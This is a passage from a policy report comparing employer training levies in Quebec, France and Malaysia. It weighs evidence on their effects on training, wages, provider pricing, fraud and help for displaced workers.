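The totals are unstable, as an earlier version of the study shows. In *Quels sont les impacts de la Loi favorisant le développement*, Dostie (2010) warned that it was hard to tell whether the changes came from the reform or from chance. One estimate in that report shows on-the-job training rising by 28.7 points, four times the rise in the raw figures. The most precise estimate, based on employees' own answers, shows classroom training falling by 5.9 points and on-the-job training rising by 15.8. If that estimate were right, the exemption would have increased the number of people trained.

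The 2010 report also splits the medium-sized group by payroll, and the results support the idea that firms were responding to the law. Among workplaces with payrolls between $500,000 and $1 million, the share offering any classroom training fell from 63% to 47% between 2003 and 2005, while the share offering on-the-job training rose by 13.6 percentage points. Among those with payrolls between $250,000 and $500,000, the classroom share fell by 2.7 points and the on-the-job share rose by 3.0. Many of these smaller firms had already been ignoring the rule, so removing it changed little.

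The estimates are probably too small, because the law applies to a firm's whole payroll but Statistics Canada recorded the payroll of each workplace. A branch of a supermarket chain might therefore be counted as exempt even though the chain was subject to the law, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

### Outside trainers, wages and profits

If firms choose training they can prove they bought, they should also prefer outside trainers. Gagnon and Smith, sociologists at McGill University, used the same survey to compare Quebec with Ontario, British Columbia and the Atlantic provinces. Between 1999 and 2005, about 34% of employees in Quebec reported formal training in a given year, about the same as elsewhere. Only 18% reported on-the-job training, against 35% in Ontario and 30% in the Atlantic provinces. Outside trainers provided Quebec's formal training in about two-thirds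 of cases, compared with roughly half in Ontario. On-the-job training in Quebec was almost twice as likely to involve an outsider.

Gagnon and Smith trace this to the way the government checked spending. Any course from an accredited provider counted automatically, so hiring one helped a firm avoid disputes with auditors. A firm that had never trained anyone might also have needed outside help, which would be a reasonable use of the money. The survey cannot separate the two motives. Neither study covered providers' prices, so nobody knows whether course sellers took part of the benefit by charging more.

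The law is a weaker explanation for Quebec's shortage of on-the-job training. As the table above shows, 11% of employees in Quebec's smallest workplaces received it in 2003, compared with 31% in Ontario's. Among workplaces with payrolls over $1 million, which the law covered, Quebec was slightly ahead. Gagnon and Smith point out that the law also covered some small offices, because they belong to larger firms or employ enough well-paid staff. But the gap was widest where the law mostly did not apply, so it must have other causes too. There are no figures from before 1995 to show how old the gap is.

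Gagnon and Smith found that employees in Quebec who had received on-the-job training earned about 6% more than those who had not, after allowing for education, occupation, industry and other differences. In the other provinces, the difference was close to zero. A second method, which partly adjusts for fixed differences between individuals, reduced the difference in Quebec to about 2%. By this method, formal training was associated with about 3% higher pay in Quebec, within the range of the other provinces.

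The first result does not show that the law worked, because the premium is for on-the-job training, which the law discouraged. Gagnon and Smith suggest that because on-the-job training is scarce in Quebec, employers give it to their most able staff, who would have earned more in any case. The estimates for formal training don't isolate the law's effect either, because they average over all courses, including those that firms would have bought without a law. A fair test would need the earnings of workers who took a course only because of the 1% rule, and neither study can identify them.

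Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec firms training more but not improving bottom line* describes a study by Robert Haccoun, a human resources professor, from the years when the threshold was $250,000. Haccoun found that Ontario firms consistently spent less on training than Quebec firms, but that the extra spending in Quebec seemed to have little effect on profits. This could be because firms bought courses to satisfy the tax authority, or because the courses worked and employees took the gain in higher pay. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that firms had been missing a profitable investment than against the training itself.

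### The second exemption and the 2026 review

In 2015 the government raised the threshold from $1 million to $2 million, again to reduce paperwork. This time the employment ministry commissioned its own surveys, covering 2014 and 2018. The second drew responses from 5,441 employers. The results look much better for the law.

Among employers with payrolls between $1 million and $2 million, the share offering structured training fell from 85.4% to 70.7%. It fell much less in the payroll bands on either side, from 54.5% to 51.8% below and from 95.1% to 93.7% above. After adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics, Savard and Blais estimate that the exemption cut the chance of offering training by 14 to 17 percentage points. When they compared only employers close to each threshold, the estimate was 10 to 14 points. They also tested whether some other event had affected neighbouring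 employers and found no sign of one. With only two survey years, though, they could not check whether the groups had followed the same trend before 2014.

The employers that stopped were mainly those that might be expected to have the least use for courses. The fall was 17 points among employers that had introduced no new technology or way of working, and 8 points among those that had. It was about 10 points in service industries with many skilled staff and 21 points in construction.

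Savard and Blais did not examine whether these employers turned to informal training instead, though they read one finding as evidence against it. Among employers that offered no structured training, the share saying they preferred informal training fell from 62.0% in 2014 to 47.8% in 2018. But the group giving reasons doubled, from 14.6% to 29.3% of employers in the band, so those citing informal training rose from about 9% to 14% of all employers in the band. That is a small piece of evidence for the swap that Dostie found. A proper test is no longer possible with the same data, because Statistics Canada has discontinued the survey that measured both kinds of training.

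Dostie returned to the subject with two colleagues at CIRANO, a Montreal research centre. In *Étude rétrospective et prospective de la loi favorisant le développement*, Dostie, Dufour and Merrigan (2026) conclude that the law has made firms substantially more likely to offer training. They add that Quebec has caught up with the other provinces in work-related training, and that the grant programmes other provinces use have many administrative problems and do no better. But they also say the law's effectiveness is hard to judge, because there is no good information on how it changes the mix of training that firms use, and nobody has studied the quality of the courses it encourages or their effect on productivity.

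This can be reconciled with Dostie's earlier finding that the law had no effect on total training, which included informal teaching that the later surveys left out. Firms cut recognised training after each exemption, so the law must have been raising it. The studies also measure different outcomes. A firm that runs one short course a year counts as offering training, so a 14-point rise in that measure could mean much more training or only a little more.

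Some of the change may also have been only in how firms reported training. Coaching counts under the law once the firm writes a plan for it, so a supervisor could teach the same thing in the same way before and after an exemption, while the firm reported structured training one year and informal training the next. CIRANO's *Quebec's 1% Act at 30*, an English summary of the review, appropriately refers to the law's influence on the training that employers report.

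Where firms did replace informal training with formal courses, workers may still have benefited, because a recognised course is easier to show to another employer than skills learned from a colleague. For someone about to lose their job, that could be worth more than the same hours of informal help. We cannot tell from Dostie's figures whether it was, and the CIRANO reviewers found no study that settles the question. They also doubt the law's premise, because they see no reason in economic theory to presume that Quebec firms would seriously underinvest in training without it.

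### Workers who lose their jobs

The duty to train can help workers only before they are displaced, by keeping them employable. In the ministry's 2018 survey, 54% of employers that trained their staff gave adapting to technological or organisational change as a reason, and 18.4% reported that training had helped them avoid layoffs. These are employers' own judgements, and many of the employers were too small for the law to cover. The share reporting avoided layoffs was almost the same in 2014, when the law covered twice as many firms.

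Firms also choose whom to train. Savard and Blais report that about half of managers and professionals received training in 2018, compared with 36% of production workers and 35% of office staff. So a bookkeeper whose work can be done by software belongs to the least trained of these groups.

The provincial fund is the part of the scheme that could reach people between jobs. Amendments adopted in 2016 allow it to pay for training the future workforce as well as current employees. In the latest official five-year report, Ministère de l'Emploi et de la Solidarité sociale's *Loi favorisant le développement et la reconnaissance des compétences de la main-d'œuvre* (2023), the minister promised to strengthen the law and adapt it to the labour market. Ordre CRHA, the professional order for human resources staff, also called for reform in its *Avis en faveur d'une réforme de la Loi favorisant le développement*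 (2025). But the fund's money under the 1% rule comes from employers that fall short of it, so this money shrinks as compliance improves. The $14.6 million that firms paid in 2004 would have covered a $5,000 course for about 2,900 people.

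## France: from a duty to spend to personal training accounts

Quebec took its 1% rule from a 1971 French law, most of which France has since abandoned. French employers still pay a training levy, but since 2015 they have not had to spend a set share of payroll on their own courses. Part of the levy now pays for training that workers choose themselves, through an account they keep when they leave a job. A smaller part pays the wages of employees who take months off to learn a new occupation. Both uses come closer to helping displaced workers than most of what Britain or Quebec does with levy money.

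### The duty to spend

The 1971 law set up a train-or-pay scheme for firms with at least ten employees. From 1972, each firm had to spend at least 0.8% of its pay bill on training its staff. Payments into a fund run by employers and unions in its industry counted towards this minimum. Governments raised the minimum in stages, and by 2004 it was 1.6% for firms with 20 or more employees.

*Does an Employer Training Levy Work?* (Greenhalgh, 2001) compares research on the duty's first 25 years with research on Britain, which by then left adult training largely to firms and workers. By 1994, French firms were spending about 3.3% of pay on training, up from 1972 and more than twice the legal minimum at the time. A firm that already spends twice the minimum has no reason to spend more because of it, so the duty probably explains little of the growth in spending at firms that trained heavily.

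The courses went mainly to people who were already doing well. In the 1970s managers and technicians were about 3.5 times as likely to get training as unskilled manual workers. Training rates then doubled for every group over two decades, so the ratio stayed the same and the gap in percentage points doubled. Large firms also trained more than small ones. Small firms saw the duty as a tax, because they trained few of their experienced staff and preferred to hire an apprentice when they needed a skill.

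French workers got longer courses than British ones. In the early 1990s, 30% of French men and 28% of French women who had trained said their latest course had lasted more than a month, compared with 12% of men and 15% of women in Britain. But slightly fewer adults trained in France than in Britain, and in both countries only about one course in seven led to a recognised qualification.

Greenhalgh thought training might raise wages less in France, because a levy that makes skills less scarce should also make them less well paid. But the estimates overlap, at 3% to 15% for French workers who stayed with their employer after a short course and 3% to 10% for British workers of all ages. Some of the French gain may reflect which workers firms chose to train. When the French economists Dominique Goux and Éric Maurin allowed for this choice and for job changes, a gain of about 7% shrank to little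 or nothing. Greenhalgh doubts the result because the adjustments were not statistically significant. This objection is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the 7% came from the training.

The duty also did not end poaching. French workers who moved to another employer in the same industry after a course gained more than those who stayed, which suggests that the firms doing the training paid less than the new skills were worth and that rivals benefited. This fits Stevens's argument that a levy on wages does not solve the poaching problem.

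A comparison of two countries cannot isolate the effect of a levy, and France was also keeping more pupils in school. Greenhalgh attributes most of the rise in French qualifications to young people entering work and little of it to employers' courses. She still thought Britain might benefit from adopting a levy, provided it took account of profits as well as pay and required firms to spend a set share on their less skilled staff.

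### Why France gave up most of the duty

In 2006 the French economists Pierre Cahuc and André Zylberberg called the country's adult training a system adrift. Greenhalgh's review helps explain why. The minimum made little difference to firms that trained heavily, small firms paid it as a tax, and the least skilled got the fewest courses. A spending rule also rewards firms for what they can document, and in Quebec such a rule led some firms to replace on-the-job teaching with courses they could declare. In December 2013 employers' groups and unions agreed to drop the duty to spend, and Parliament passed the change in March 2014.

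From 2015 the compulsory charge on firms with 20 or more staff fell from 1.6% to 1% of pay, mainly because firms no longer had to spend 0.9% on their own training plans. Employers must instead hold regular career interviews with their staff, and those that don't can owe €3,000 to the employee's training account. These penalties came to about €182 million between 2020 and 2024, according to *Le compte personnel de formation* (2025) by France compétences, the public body that now distributes the levy. Workers had used only about €8 million of this, partly because they must spend their ordinary credit first.

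No study seems to have isolated how dropping the duty to spend affected training. Doing so would be hard because the same law created the personal accounts. Employers still train their staff. France spent €56.6 billion on adult training and apprenticeships in 2024, of which about €23.6 billion was direct spending by firms and public services on their own staff, according to France compétences' *Panorama de l'usage des fonds sur l'année 2024* (2025). In a 2022–23 national survey described by ASEM Education, an Asian and European forum, 43% of people in the workforce had trained in the past year, 8% had wanted to but lacked the opportunity, and 49% had not wanted any training. These figures don't show whether employers' training grew or shrank after the reform.

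### An account in hours

The new scheme was the *compte personnel de formation* (CPF), an individual learning account. An OECD paper, *Individualising training access schemes*, describes it as the only such account in the world in which training rights build up over time, whereas Singapore's training credit comes in occasional lump sums.

At first, workers earned credit in hours of training. A full-time worker earned 24 hours a year until the account held 120, then 12 hours a year up to 150. Workers with few qualifications earned 48 hours a year, up to 400. To use the hours, a worker picked a course from an approved list and applied to the training fund for their industry. The fund paid the provider and deducted the hours from the account.

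Each fund capped the hourly rate it would pay for each type of course. If a worker with 120 hours of credit chose a 50-hour course at €80 an hour and the fund's cap was €60, the fund paid €3,000 of the €4,000 bill and the worker had 70 hours left. The remaining €1,000 came from the worker or from a top-up that the fund could grant at its discretion.

Firms paid 0.2% of their pay bill to their industry's fund to finance the accounts. Money the fund did not spend went to other industries, so funds had good reason to set high caps. A labour ministry official told the economists Éloïse Corazza and Francesco Filippucci that funds would accept whatever cap used up the money.

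In January 2019 the government replaced all these caps with a single rate of €15 an hour. Funds could now keep unspent money to pay for apprenticeships in their own industry, so they no longer had a reason to be generous. Before the change, the account covered the full price of almost 80% of courses, but in 2019 that share fell by nearly half.

### Who gained from the subsidy

*Who Profits from General Training Subsidies?* (Corazza and Filippucci, 2022) uses this change as a natural experiment to test whether a training subsidy benefits workers or course providers. Until November 2019 workers still applied to their industry's fund, so the main difference was how much each hour of training credit was worth. Some workers lost far more than others. Someone whose fund had paid up to €80 an hour for a language course lost up to €65 an hour, while someone whose fund had paid €40 lost up to €25.

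Corazza and Filippucci compared the same course, taught at the same place to workers from the same industry, in 2018 and 2019. If the subsidy had been encouraging people to train, hours should have fallen most where the cap fell most. They found no sign that the industries facing bigger cuts were already following a different trend before the reform.

Richer funds could use discretionary top-ups to soften the cut, so Corazza and Filippucci used only the changes in subsidy that resulted from the new official rate, which no fund had chosen. The caps fell by about €33 an hour on average. For each euro off the cap, the subsidy that funds paid fell by only 18 cents, or about €6 an hour in total. The subsidy fell by less than the cap because some courses had cost less than the old cap and because top-ups offset part of the cut.

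Total hours of training did not change measurably. Corazza and Filippucci write that they can rule out an effect larger than 10%, but their published margins of error look wider than that, and are consistent with the reform having cut hours by about 15% or raised them by about 20%.

The result on prices is firmer. For every euro of subsidy lost, providers cut their price by 53 cents, with a margin of error from about 27 to 79 cents. If the subsidy on a course priced at €80 an hour fell by €10, the provider would lower the price to €74.70, and the worker or someone else would have to cover the other €4.70. By the same logic, providers had been keeping just over half of each extra euro before the cut. The study is the clearest measurement of this provider capture in any levy-funded scheme discussed so far.

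The subsidy went to the providers' owners. A 10% cut in it lowered providers' revenue by about 2.6% and their profits by about 1.7%, while their wage bills and staff numbers did not change measurably. Revenue fell only among providers that got a sizeable share of their income from the accounts, as one would expect if the cut was the cause.

### Why providers could keep half

It may seem natural that a seller shares in a subsidy, but in a competitive market these results would be odd. The standard formula for the share that reaches the buyer is:

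buyer's share = responsiveness of supply ÷ (responsiveness of supply + responsiveness of demand)

Responsiveness here means the percentage change in hours offered or bought when the price changes by 1%. Corazza and Filippucci found that workers bought about the same number of hours whatever the subsidy, so the responsiveness of demand is close to zero. The formula then gives a buyer's share of 100%. Providers still have to teach the same hours at the same cost, and competition holds the price near that cost, so the whole subsidy should go to the trainee. However, Corazza and Filippucci measured a share of 47%.

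A competitive market could produce 47% only if supply were also almost completely fixed. An earlier version, *Who Profits from Training Subsidies?* (Corazza and Filippucci, 2022), attributed the result to supply being 15% to 50% less responsive than demand. Fixed supply is hard to believe over more than a few months, since a language school can hire another teacher. Corazza and Filippucci now prefer the explanation that providers have market power, meaning they can charge more than a course costs to run without losing their customers to a rival.

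Suppose a language lesson costs a school €30 an hour to provide and the account covers up to €60. A worker who pays nothing has no reason to prefer a school that charges €40 to one that charges €60. A rival could try to win customers with better teaching at the same price. Poor quality was among users' most significant concerns in a 2018 French labour ministry study, but workers cannot judge the teaching until they have taken the course. So the school charges close to €60 and keeps the margin. When the account no longer covers the full price, the worker starts to care about it, and the school gives up part of its margin to avoid losing the sale.

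France requires training providers to hold a certificate before they can receive public money, which screens out some bad courses but also keeps out some competitors. Governments that subsidise training have to decide how much competition to give up to screen out bad courses.

The explanation is plausible but unproven because Corazza and Filippucci's data cannot separate market power from fixed supply, as they acknowledge. They point out that lower profits did not drive providers out of the market, which suggests weak competition. But that evidence is thin, because their estimate for the number of providers offering each course implies a fall of about 6% for a 10% subsidy cut and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

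Their results also concern how large the subsidy should be, not whether to have one. Workers who took the same courses at a lower subsidy might have taken fewer with no subsidy. But on these figures, most of the last few euros an hour that levy payers contributed were deadweight.

### Buying courses through an app

In November 2019 the government took the industry funds out of the process. Workers now hold credit in euros and buy courses through Mon Compte Formation, an app run by the state-owned bank Caisse des dépôts. Anyone who works at least half-time earns €500 a year, up to €5,000. Disabled workers and those without a basic vocational qualification earn €800 a year, up to €8,000.

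The worker logs in to the app, sees the balance and searches a catalogue of courses by occupation, place or price. When the worker asks for a place, the provider sends a quote. The app works out how much of it the balance covers, and the worker accepts and pays any shortfall by card. The Caisse des dépôts then pays the provider with money from France compétences.

That money comes from the levy, which is now 0.55% of pay for firms with fewer than 11 employees and 1% for larger ones. In 2025 the levy raised €6.8 billion and a separate apprenticeship tax raised €3.9 billion. France compétences spends the two together. Capus (2026), in *La régulation du compte personnel de formation*, a report for the Senate's finance committee, finds that apprenticeships took about €9.7 billion of France compétences' €13.8 billion budget that year and the accounts almost €2 billion. A worker's balance is therefore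 a claim on future levy money, with no savings behind it. France compétences has run large deficits, which the state has partly covered.

Making the subsidy simpler to claim raised purchases of subsidised courses from about 500,000 in 2018 to 2.1 million in 2021, whereas Corazza and Filippucci found that changing the subsidy itself had no visible effect on training. But some of these courses replaced ones that people would have paid for themselves. Driving lessons are the most likely example. Their share of purchases rose from 16% in 2021 to 36% in 2024, after Parliament extended the accounts to motorcycle licences.

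### The Senate's review

In July 2026 Senator Emmanuel Capus, who wrote the finance committee's report, judged that the accounts had succeeded in numbers but that their effect on careers was uncertain. They cost €1.8 billion in 2025 by one of the report's counts and €1.97 billion by another. Only 17.4% of the courses taken that year led to a full vocational qualification. Most of the rest led to shorter certificates in subjects such as languages and office software, or to no certificate, as with driving lessons and skills assessments.

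Capus also reports that only 57% of trainees successfully complete their course. More exactly, according to France compétences, a 2022 survey found that people whose courses were due to end in November 2021 had obtained 57% of the certificates they were studying for. Only 7% failed the exam, while 36% never sat it. Some had found the course worse than they expected, and others had vague plans, had fallen ill or had moved house.

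The survey provides little evidence on whether the courses worked. Eight or nine months after finishing, 35% of the people who had been looking for work had a job, and 26% of employees had made some kind of career move. Neither figure has a comparison group, and many jobseekers find work within nine months without a course. One in five users had no career aim.

Foreign-language courses cost the public €176.50 per hour of teaching on average, 16 times as much as courses leading to a full qualification. The gap is consistent with a market in which buyers give little thought to price, but it does not prove that language schools overcharge, because a private lesson costs more per person than a class.

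The Sénat's *La régulation du compte personnel de formation (CPF)* (2026), a summary of the review, describes providers that paid account holders kickbacks for courses that never took place, criminals who stole people's identities to spend their credit, and providers that sold remote language or software courses far above their real cost. Fraud is hard to measure, and the summary estimates it at between €43 million and €250 million a year. The lower figure counts only the cases that reached Tracfin, France's financial intelligence unit, in 2021. The higher figure is inferred from what happened after the government tightened the rules in late 2022. Even at €250 million, fraud would have taken about a tenth of what the accounts cost in 2022.

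Stricter checks have reduced the number of providers on the app from more than 20,000 in early 2022 to about 14,000. The Caisse des dépôts says it protected nearly €104 million from fraud in 2025. According to Capus, many of the fraudsters have moved on to apprenticeships, which have a much larger budget.

The government has also made the accounts less generous. Since May 2024 people in work have had to pay about €100 towards each course unless their employer contributes, while jobseekers are exempt. The deputy Neuder noted in *CPF : Pour une gestion paritaire et un échelonnement du reste à charge* that the 2026 budget bill would raise this to €150, although Capus still gives €100. In 2026 the government capped the credit a worker can use at €1,500 for most short certificates, €1,600 for a skills assessment and €900 for a car or motorcycle licence. Only jobseekers and people with outside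 funding can now use an account for such a licence.

| Measure | Estimated saving in a full year |
|---|---|
| Caps on credit for short certificates and skills assessments | €410 million |
| Limits on driving licences | €302 million |
| Charge of about €100 a course | €177 million |
| End of funding for courses on starting a business | €60 million |
| Total | €949 million |

The April 2026 budget for the accounts was €1.36 billion, about 30% below what they cost the year before.

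The €100 charge affected at least when people bought training. Purchases other than motorcycle lessons were 50% higher in April 2024, the last month before the charge began, than in April 2023. People who were not registered as jobseekers accounted for most of the rush. The visible fee seems to have mattered to buyers in a way that the hidden cut of 2019 did not, but a rush to beat a deadline shows less about how much training people will buy in the long run.

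### Who uses the accounts

The review's findings on access are more favourable. Managers make up 21% of the accounts' users and 23% of private-sector employees. People with at most the *baccalauréat*, the exam at the end of secondary school, make up 58% of users and 56% of employees. About half of users are women, and one in ten is 56 or older. The mix of users is close to that of the workforce, which was never the case under the old duty to spend, but the accounts do not favour less qualified workers.

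This balance may be weakening. Among people in work who took a course in 2024, 32% had not reached the *baccalauréat*, down from an average of 38% over the previous three years. Capus thinks the €100 charge slightly reduced use by people below management level.

Displaced workers can also use the accounts, whereas they cannot use Britain's short courses. Jobseekers made 34% of purchases in 2024, or more than 470,000. Their courses averaged 92 hours, compared with 53 for people in work, and they received unemployment benefit or another allowance during about 71% of them.

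The sums are small for a change of occupation, though. Courses leading to a full qualification cost about €10 an hour, so a bookkeeper with a full €5,000 balance could buy 500 hours of teaching, roughly half the length of an average French career-change course. Credit also does little for someone who has no plan for using it. Some employers must add at least €3,000 to the accounts of workers they dismiss for refusing new contract terms under a company agreement. These employers paid in about €15 million between 2020 and 2024, and the workers spent no more than about €2 million of it.

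### Paid leave to change occupation

France also uses the levy to pay for training for workers who plan to change occupation. Under the *projet de transition professionnelle*, or career-change leave, an employee takes time off to train for a different occupation and continues to receive a wage. The scheme replaced an older form of training leave in 2019, and it is the closest any of these countries comes to a levy for transitions.

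The leave is open to private-sector employees who have worked long enough, under conditions that vary by type of contract. The employee chooses a course that leads to a recognised certificate and, if it takes place in working hours, asks the employer for leave. A regional committee of employers' and unions' representatives then decides whether the plan makes sense, the course suits it and jobs are available afterwards. If the committee approves, it pays for the course, some travel and lodging, and the wage. Employees who earn up to twice the minimum wage keep their full pay. Those who earn more receive 90% of their salary in the first year and 60% after that, and pay a small part of the course fees.

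The committees work within a fixed annual budget and turned down a quarter of eligible applications in 2024. France compétences' *Le projet de transition professionnelle* (2026) reports that the committees approved 16,315 applications, at a total cost of €490 million. The health insurance system paid about €24 million of this for workers in physically demanding jobs, and the levy paid most of the rest. The table compares the leave with the personal accounts.

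| 2024 | Personal account | Career-change leave |
|---|---|---|
| Courses funded | 1.39 million | 16,315 |
| Average length | 61 hours | 947 hours |
| Average cost | €1,647, excluding any wages | €30,057 |
| Teaching cost | about €1,500 | €7,414 |
| Wages during the course | not counted | €19,385 |
| Running costs | about €55 | €2,846 |
| Trainees who got the certificate | 57% (courses ending in 2021) | 94% |

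Nearly two-thirds of the money replaces wages. Someone has to cover this cost whenever adults retrain for a new occupation, and a levy that pays only for teaching, like Britain's, leaves the cost to the worker or the new employer.

The leave reaches workers whom employers tend to overlook. Clerical, sales and service staff make up 60% of those who take it, twice their share of private-sector employees. Managers make up 8%, compared with 23% of private-sector employees. The most common courses train people as care assistants, lorry drivers and medical secretaries.

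Six months after their course, 59% of people in a 2024 survey had a job related to it. Another 17% had returned to their old job but still hoped to change, 14% had no job but were still trying to change, and 8% had given up. The share in a related job was highest for health courses, at 85%. More than half of those who changed occupation earned more than before.

These results are good, but they overstate the scheme's effect. There is no comparison group, and the trainees themselves judged whether their job was related to the course. The committees pick people with sound plans and good prospects, many of whom would have found a way to change occupation without the leave. This selection also makes the 94% success rate a poor comparison with the 57% for personal accounts. Even so, these trainees finished courses nine times as long as the certificate courses that account holders take, which suggests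 that a wage and a vetted plan help people finish.

For people whose jobs AI may eliminate, the main drawback is that the leave is for employees, and 94% of those who took it had permanent contracts. A bookkeeper who sees the work disappearing can apply, but one who has already lost the job must usually rely on the personal account and the employment service. The committees also have to guess which occupations will last. Among workers leaving physically demanding jobs, the most common choice in 2024 was a certificate in bookkeeping and administration for small firms, the kind of office work that software is taking over.

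The other limit is scale, as the leave reached about one worker in 1,800 in 2024. The €1.97 billion spent on personal accounts in 2025 would have paid for about 65,000 career changes at €30,000 each, and the whole €6.8 billion training levy would have paid for about 225,000.

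## Malaysia and Singapore: levies paid back through a public agency

Malaysia leaves the choice of training to employers, whereas France handed part of its levy to workers. Malaysian employers pay into accounts held by a public agency and draw the money back when they train somebody. Singapore charges employers much less, and its agency pools the money instead of holding it in employer accounts. The agency decides which courses and people to subsidise.

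### How an employer's account works in Malaysia

Malaysia's Human Resources Development Fund opened in 1993 for manufacturers with at least 50 workers. In 1995 the government added some smaller manufacturers and several service industries, such as hotels and telecoms. In 2021 it extended the levy to almost the whole private sector, and the agency that runs the fund took the name HRD Corp.

*Comparative Analysis of Skills Development Systems* (Gog, Yang and Wantanasombut, 2026), a study for Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning, describes Malaysia's current levy rules. An employer with ten or more Malaysian staff pays 1% of their basic wages and fixed allowances every month. Firms with five to nine Malaysian staff may join at half that rate. Foreign workers do not count, so a firm that relies on migrants pays little.

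A firm with 50 Malaysian employees who each earn RM3,000 (3,000 ringgit) a month pays a levy of RM1,500 a month, so its account receives RM18,000 a year. To spend the money, the firm asks the agency to approve a course in advance. It usually picks a certified provider, though it can use its own trainers. It can then claim fees, travel, lodging and equipment from its account. The firm forfeits any money it doesn't use within 24 months.

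The fund told the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2012) that it returned the levy "dollar for dollar". In the late 1990s it paid back only 80% of the cost of technical, craft and computer courses, 75% of most others and 50% of courses abroad, according to *Personalentwicklung und berufliche Bildung in Malaysia* (Menkhoff, 2000). No employer could claim more than it had paid in.

Because of that cap, the levy can raise training only in firms that would otherwise spend less than 1% of pay. In Menkhoff's 1996 survey, 41% of firms still spent less than that. Suppose the firm above would have spent RM10,000 a year on courses without any levy. It will now lose RM18,000 unless it trains, so it may well buy another RM8,000 of courses. A similar firm that already spent RM30,000 a year claims its RM18,000 back and trains no more than before, so the whole refund is deadweight. With the cap, a firm that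 trains heavily also gets no help from rivals that poach its staff.

Malaysian employers use much more of their levy than British ones did at first. HRD Corp approved RM2.62 billion of training support in 2025, 32% more than in 2024 (The Vibes, *HRD Corp approves RM2.62 billion for skills training*, 2026). That implies approvals of about RM2 billion in 2024, when the agency collected RM2.3 billion in levies (Free Malaysia Today, *RM2.3bil in levies collected by HRD Corp last year, Dewan told*, 2025). The approvals may include programmes that the levy did not fund, and firms may not complete every approved course, so employers probably use somewhat less of the levy than these figures suggest.

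### Which firms claimed, and whether training rose

The most detailed evidence on the levy's effects comes from its first years. Economists surveyed about 2,200 manufacturers in the mid-1990s, of which 1,450 were large enough that they had to register with the fund. More than a quarter of those 1,450 had not registered. About a third of the firms that had registered had never claimed anything, so for them the levy was a 1% payroll tax.

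| Workers in the firm | Eligible firms not registered | Registered firms that made no claim | Whether registered firms were more likely to increase training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 49% | 50% | No clear difference |
| 101 to 250 | not given | 41% | Yes, among firms with foreign owners |
| More than 250 | 8% | 19% | Yes |

Most of the firms that paid the levy but did not claim were training people informally, which the fund did not recognise. But 40% of them ran formal courses and still did not claim. They may have found the paperwork too much trouble or not known what they could claim.

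Large firms did most of the training. In the fund's first nine months, firms with more than 1,000 staff employed 17% of the workers in registered firms but accounted for 60% of the trainees in its main scheme. The electrical machinery industry, with 44% of employees, had more than 80% of the trainees. Many of its firms were multinationals that would probably have trained their staff without a levy. Malaysia's earlier incentive, a double tax deduction for training costs, had gone to much the same firms, and only 8% of the manufacturers surveyed had ever used it.

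Half of the registered firms said they had increased training between 1992 and 1995, compared with 27% of eligible firms that had not registered. The gap remained among medium-sized and large firms after the economists allowed for industry and for whether a firm had introduced new technology. Among purely Malaysian-owned firms, the gap was clear only in those with more than 250 workers.

Some of this gap would have appeared even if the fund had changed nothing, so the comparison doesn't show how much training the fund caused. The unregistered firms were breaking the law, and the same survey shows that firms that trained little were more likely to do this. Firms had good reason to register if they planned to expand their training, and to hide if they didn't. Employers also had to remember what they had done three years earlier, and they reported only whether training had gone up or down, so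 a single extra course counted as much as a new training centre. The economists concluded that the levy had raised training only modestly, although they thought the scheme was extremely well run.

Menkhoff's study, carried out in 1996 and 1997, reports more favourable results but has a weaker design. Menkhoff sent questionnaires to 4,245 registered firms, received 901 replies, and also analysed 13,500 evaluation forms from courses that the fund had subsidised. Among the firms that replied, 84% had received grants, 98% thought they had benefited, and 67% said their spending on training had risen clearly since the fund began. Half reported improvements such as higher output or less waste, and another 43% could not say because they had never evaluated their courses.

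The survey had no comparison group, and four in five firms did not answer. The share of respondents that had received grants was well above the share that had claimed them in the manufacturers' survey, which suggests that satisfied users were more likely to reply. Training was also becoming more common in a fast-growing economy, so a rise in spending since 1992 is weak evidence of the levy's effect.

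Menkhoff's figures are better evidence of how well the fund was run. The fund cut the average wait for approval from six weeks in 1995 to four in 1996, and the wait for payment from two and a half weeks to just over one. Between 1993 and 1997 it approved training for about 1.5 million people at a total cost of RM398 million. That is about RM258 per person, enough for a short course but not to train someone for a new occupation.

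The third piece of evidence is a survey of 817 workers in technology firms and hotels around Kuala Lumpur, Johor Bahru and Penang in 2008 and 2009. Those who had trained through the fund were more likely to change jobs. Employers would see this as confirmation that training encourages poaching, but it is good news for workers whose jobs are at risk, because it suggests that other employers value their skills. However, this is also a correlation. Ambitious workers may seek out both courses and better jobs, and firms with high staff turnover may have to train more people.

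None of the three studies shows what the levy caused. Rigorous evaluation is generally lacking elsewhere too, according to Johanson's *A review of national training funds*, a World Bank paper on more than sixty countries. Researchers could learn something about the levy's effects from the 2021 extension, which brought in many employers at once and left out those with fewer than ten Malaysian staff, much as Dostie learned from Quebec's exemption.

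### What the auditors found

Gog and colleagues argue that Malaysian employers see the levy as an asset because they can claim it back, and that this produces high compliance. In the early years, however, almost half of the smallest eligible firms had failed to register, according to the manufacturers' survey. More recent figures are mixed. Free Malaysia Today's *RM205mil in levies owed to HRD Corp, says A-G’s report* (2024) reports the auditor-general's findings that 21,058 employers owed HRD Corp RM205 million and that arrears from active employers had risen every year, from RM72 million in 2020 to RM184 million in 2023.

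But levy collections grew much faster in those years. HRD Corp's press release *National Audit Department and Public Accounts Committee Report* (2024) puts them at RM475 million in 2020 and RM2,133 million in 2023. Arrears fell from about 15% of a year's collections to about 9%. Most employers who know about the levy seem to pay it. HRD Corp blamed the arrears partly on the 2021 extension, saying that many of the new employers did not know they had to pay. Employers the agency has never identified may not appear in the arrears at all, so these figures probably overstate compliance.

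The agency listed the growth in collections alongside improvements it had made after the audit, but noted that the pandemic had depressed the earlier figures. The Star's *A-G's Report* (2024) attributes the growth more simply to the law now requiring employers in all industries to contribute.

The more serious findings concerned levies that employers had not claimed. HRD Corp moved levy payments that had gone unused for two years to a separate account and invested them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *HRD Corp has overhauled its financial management, says chairman* (2024). Scoop.my's *Make HRD Corp a statutory body, PAC tells HR Ministry* (2024) describes the findings that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in July 2024. The agency had invested RM3.77 billion of levies, equal to about 21 months of collections at the 2023 rate. Some of the investments were options, which the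 committee considered too risky for a body that is not an investment institution. The investment panel did not report to the board, on the grounds that the same person chaired both. The law requires a central bank representative on the panel, but it had not had one since 2017.

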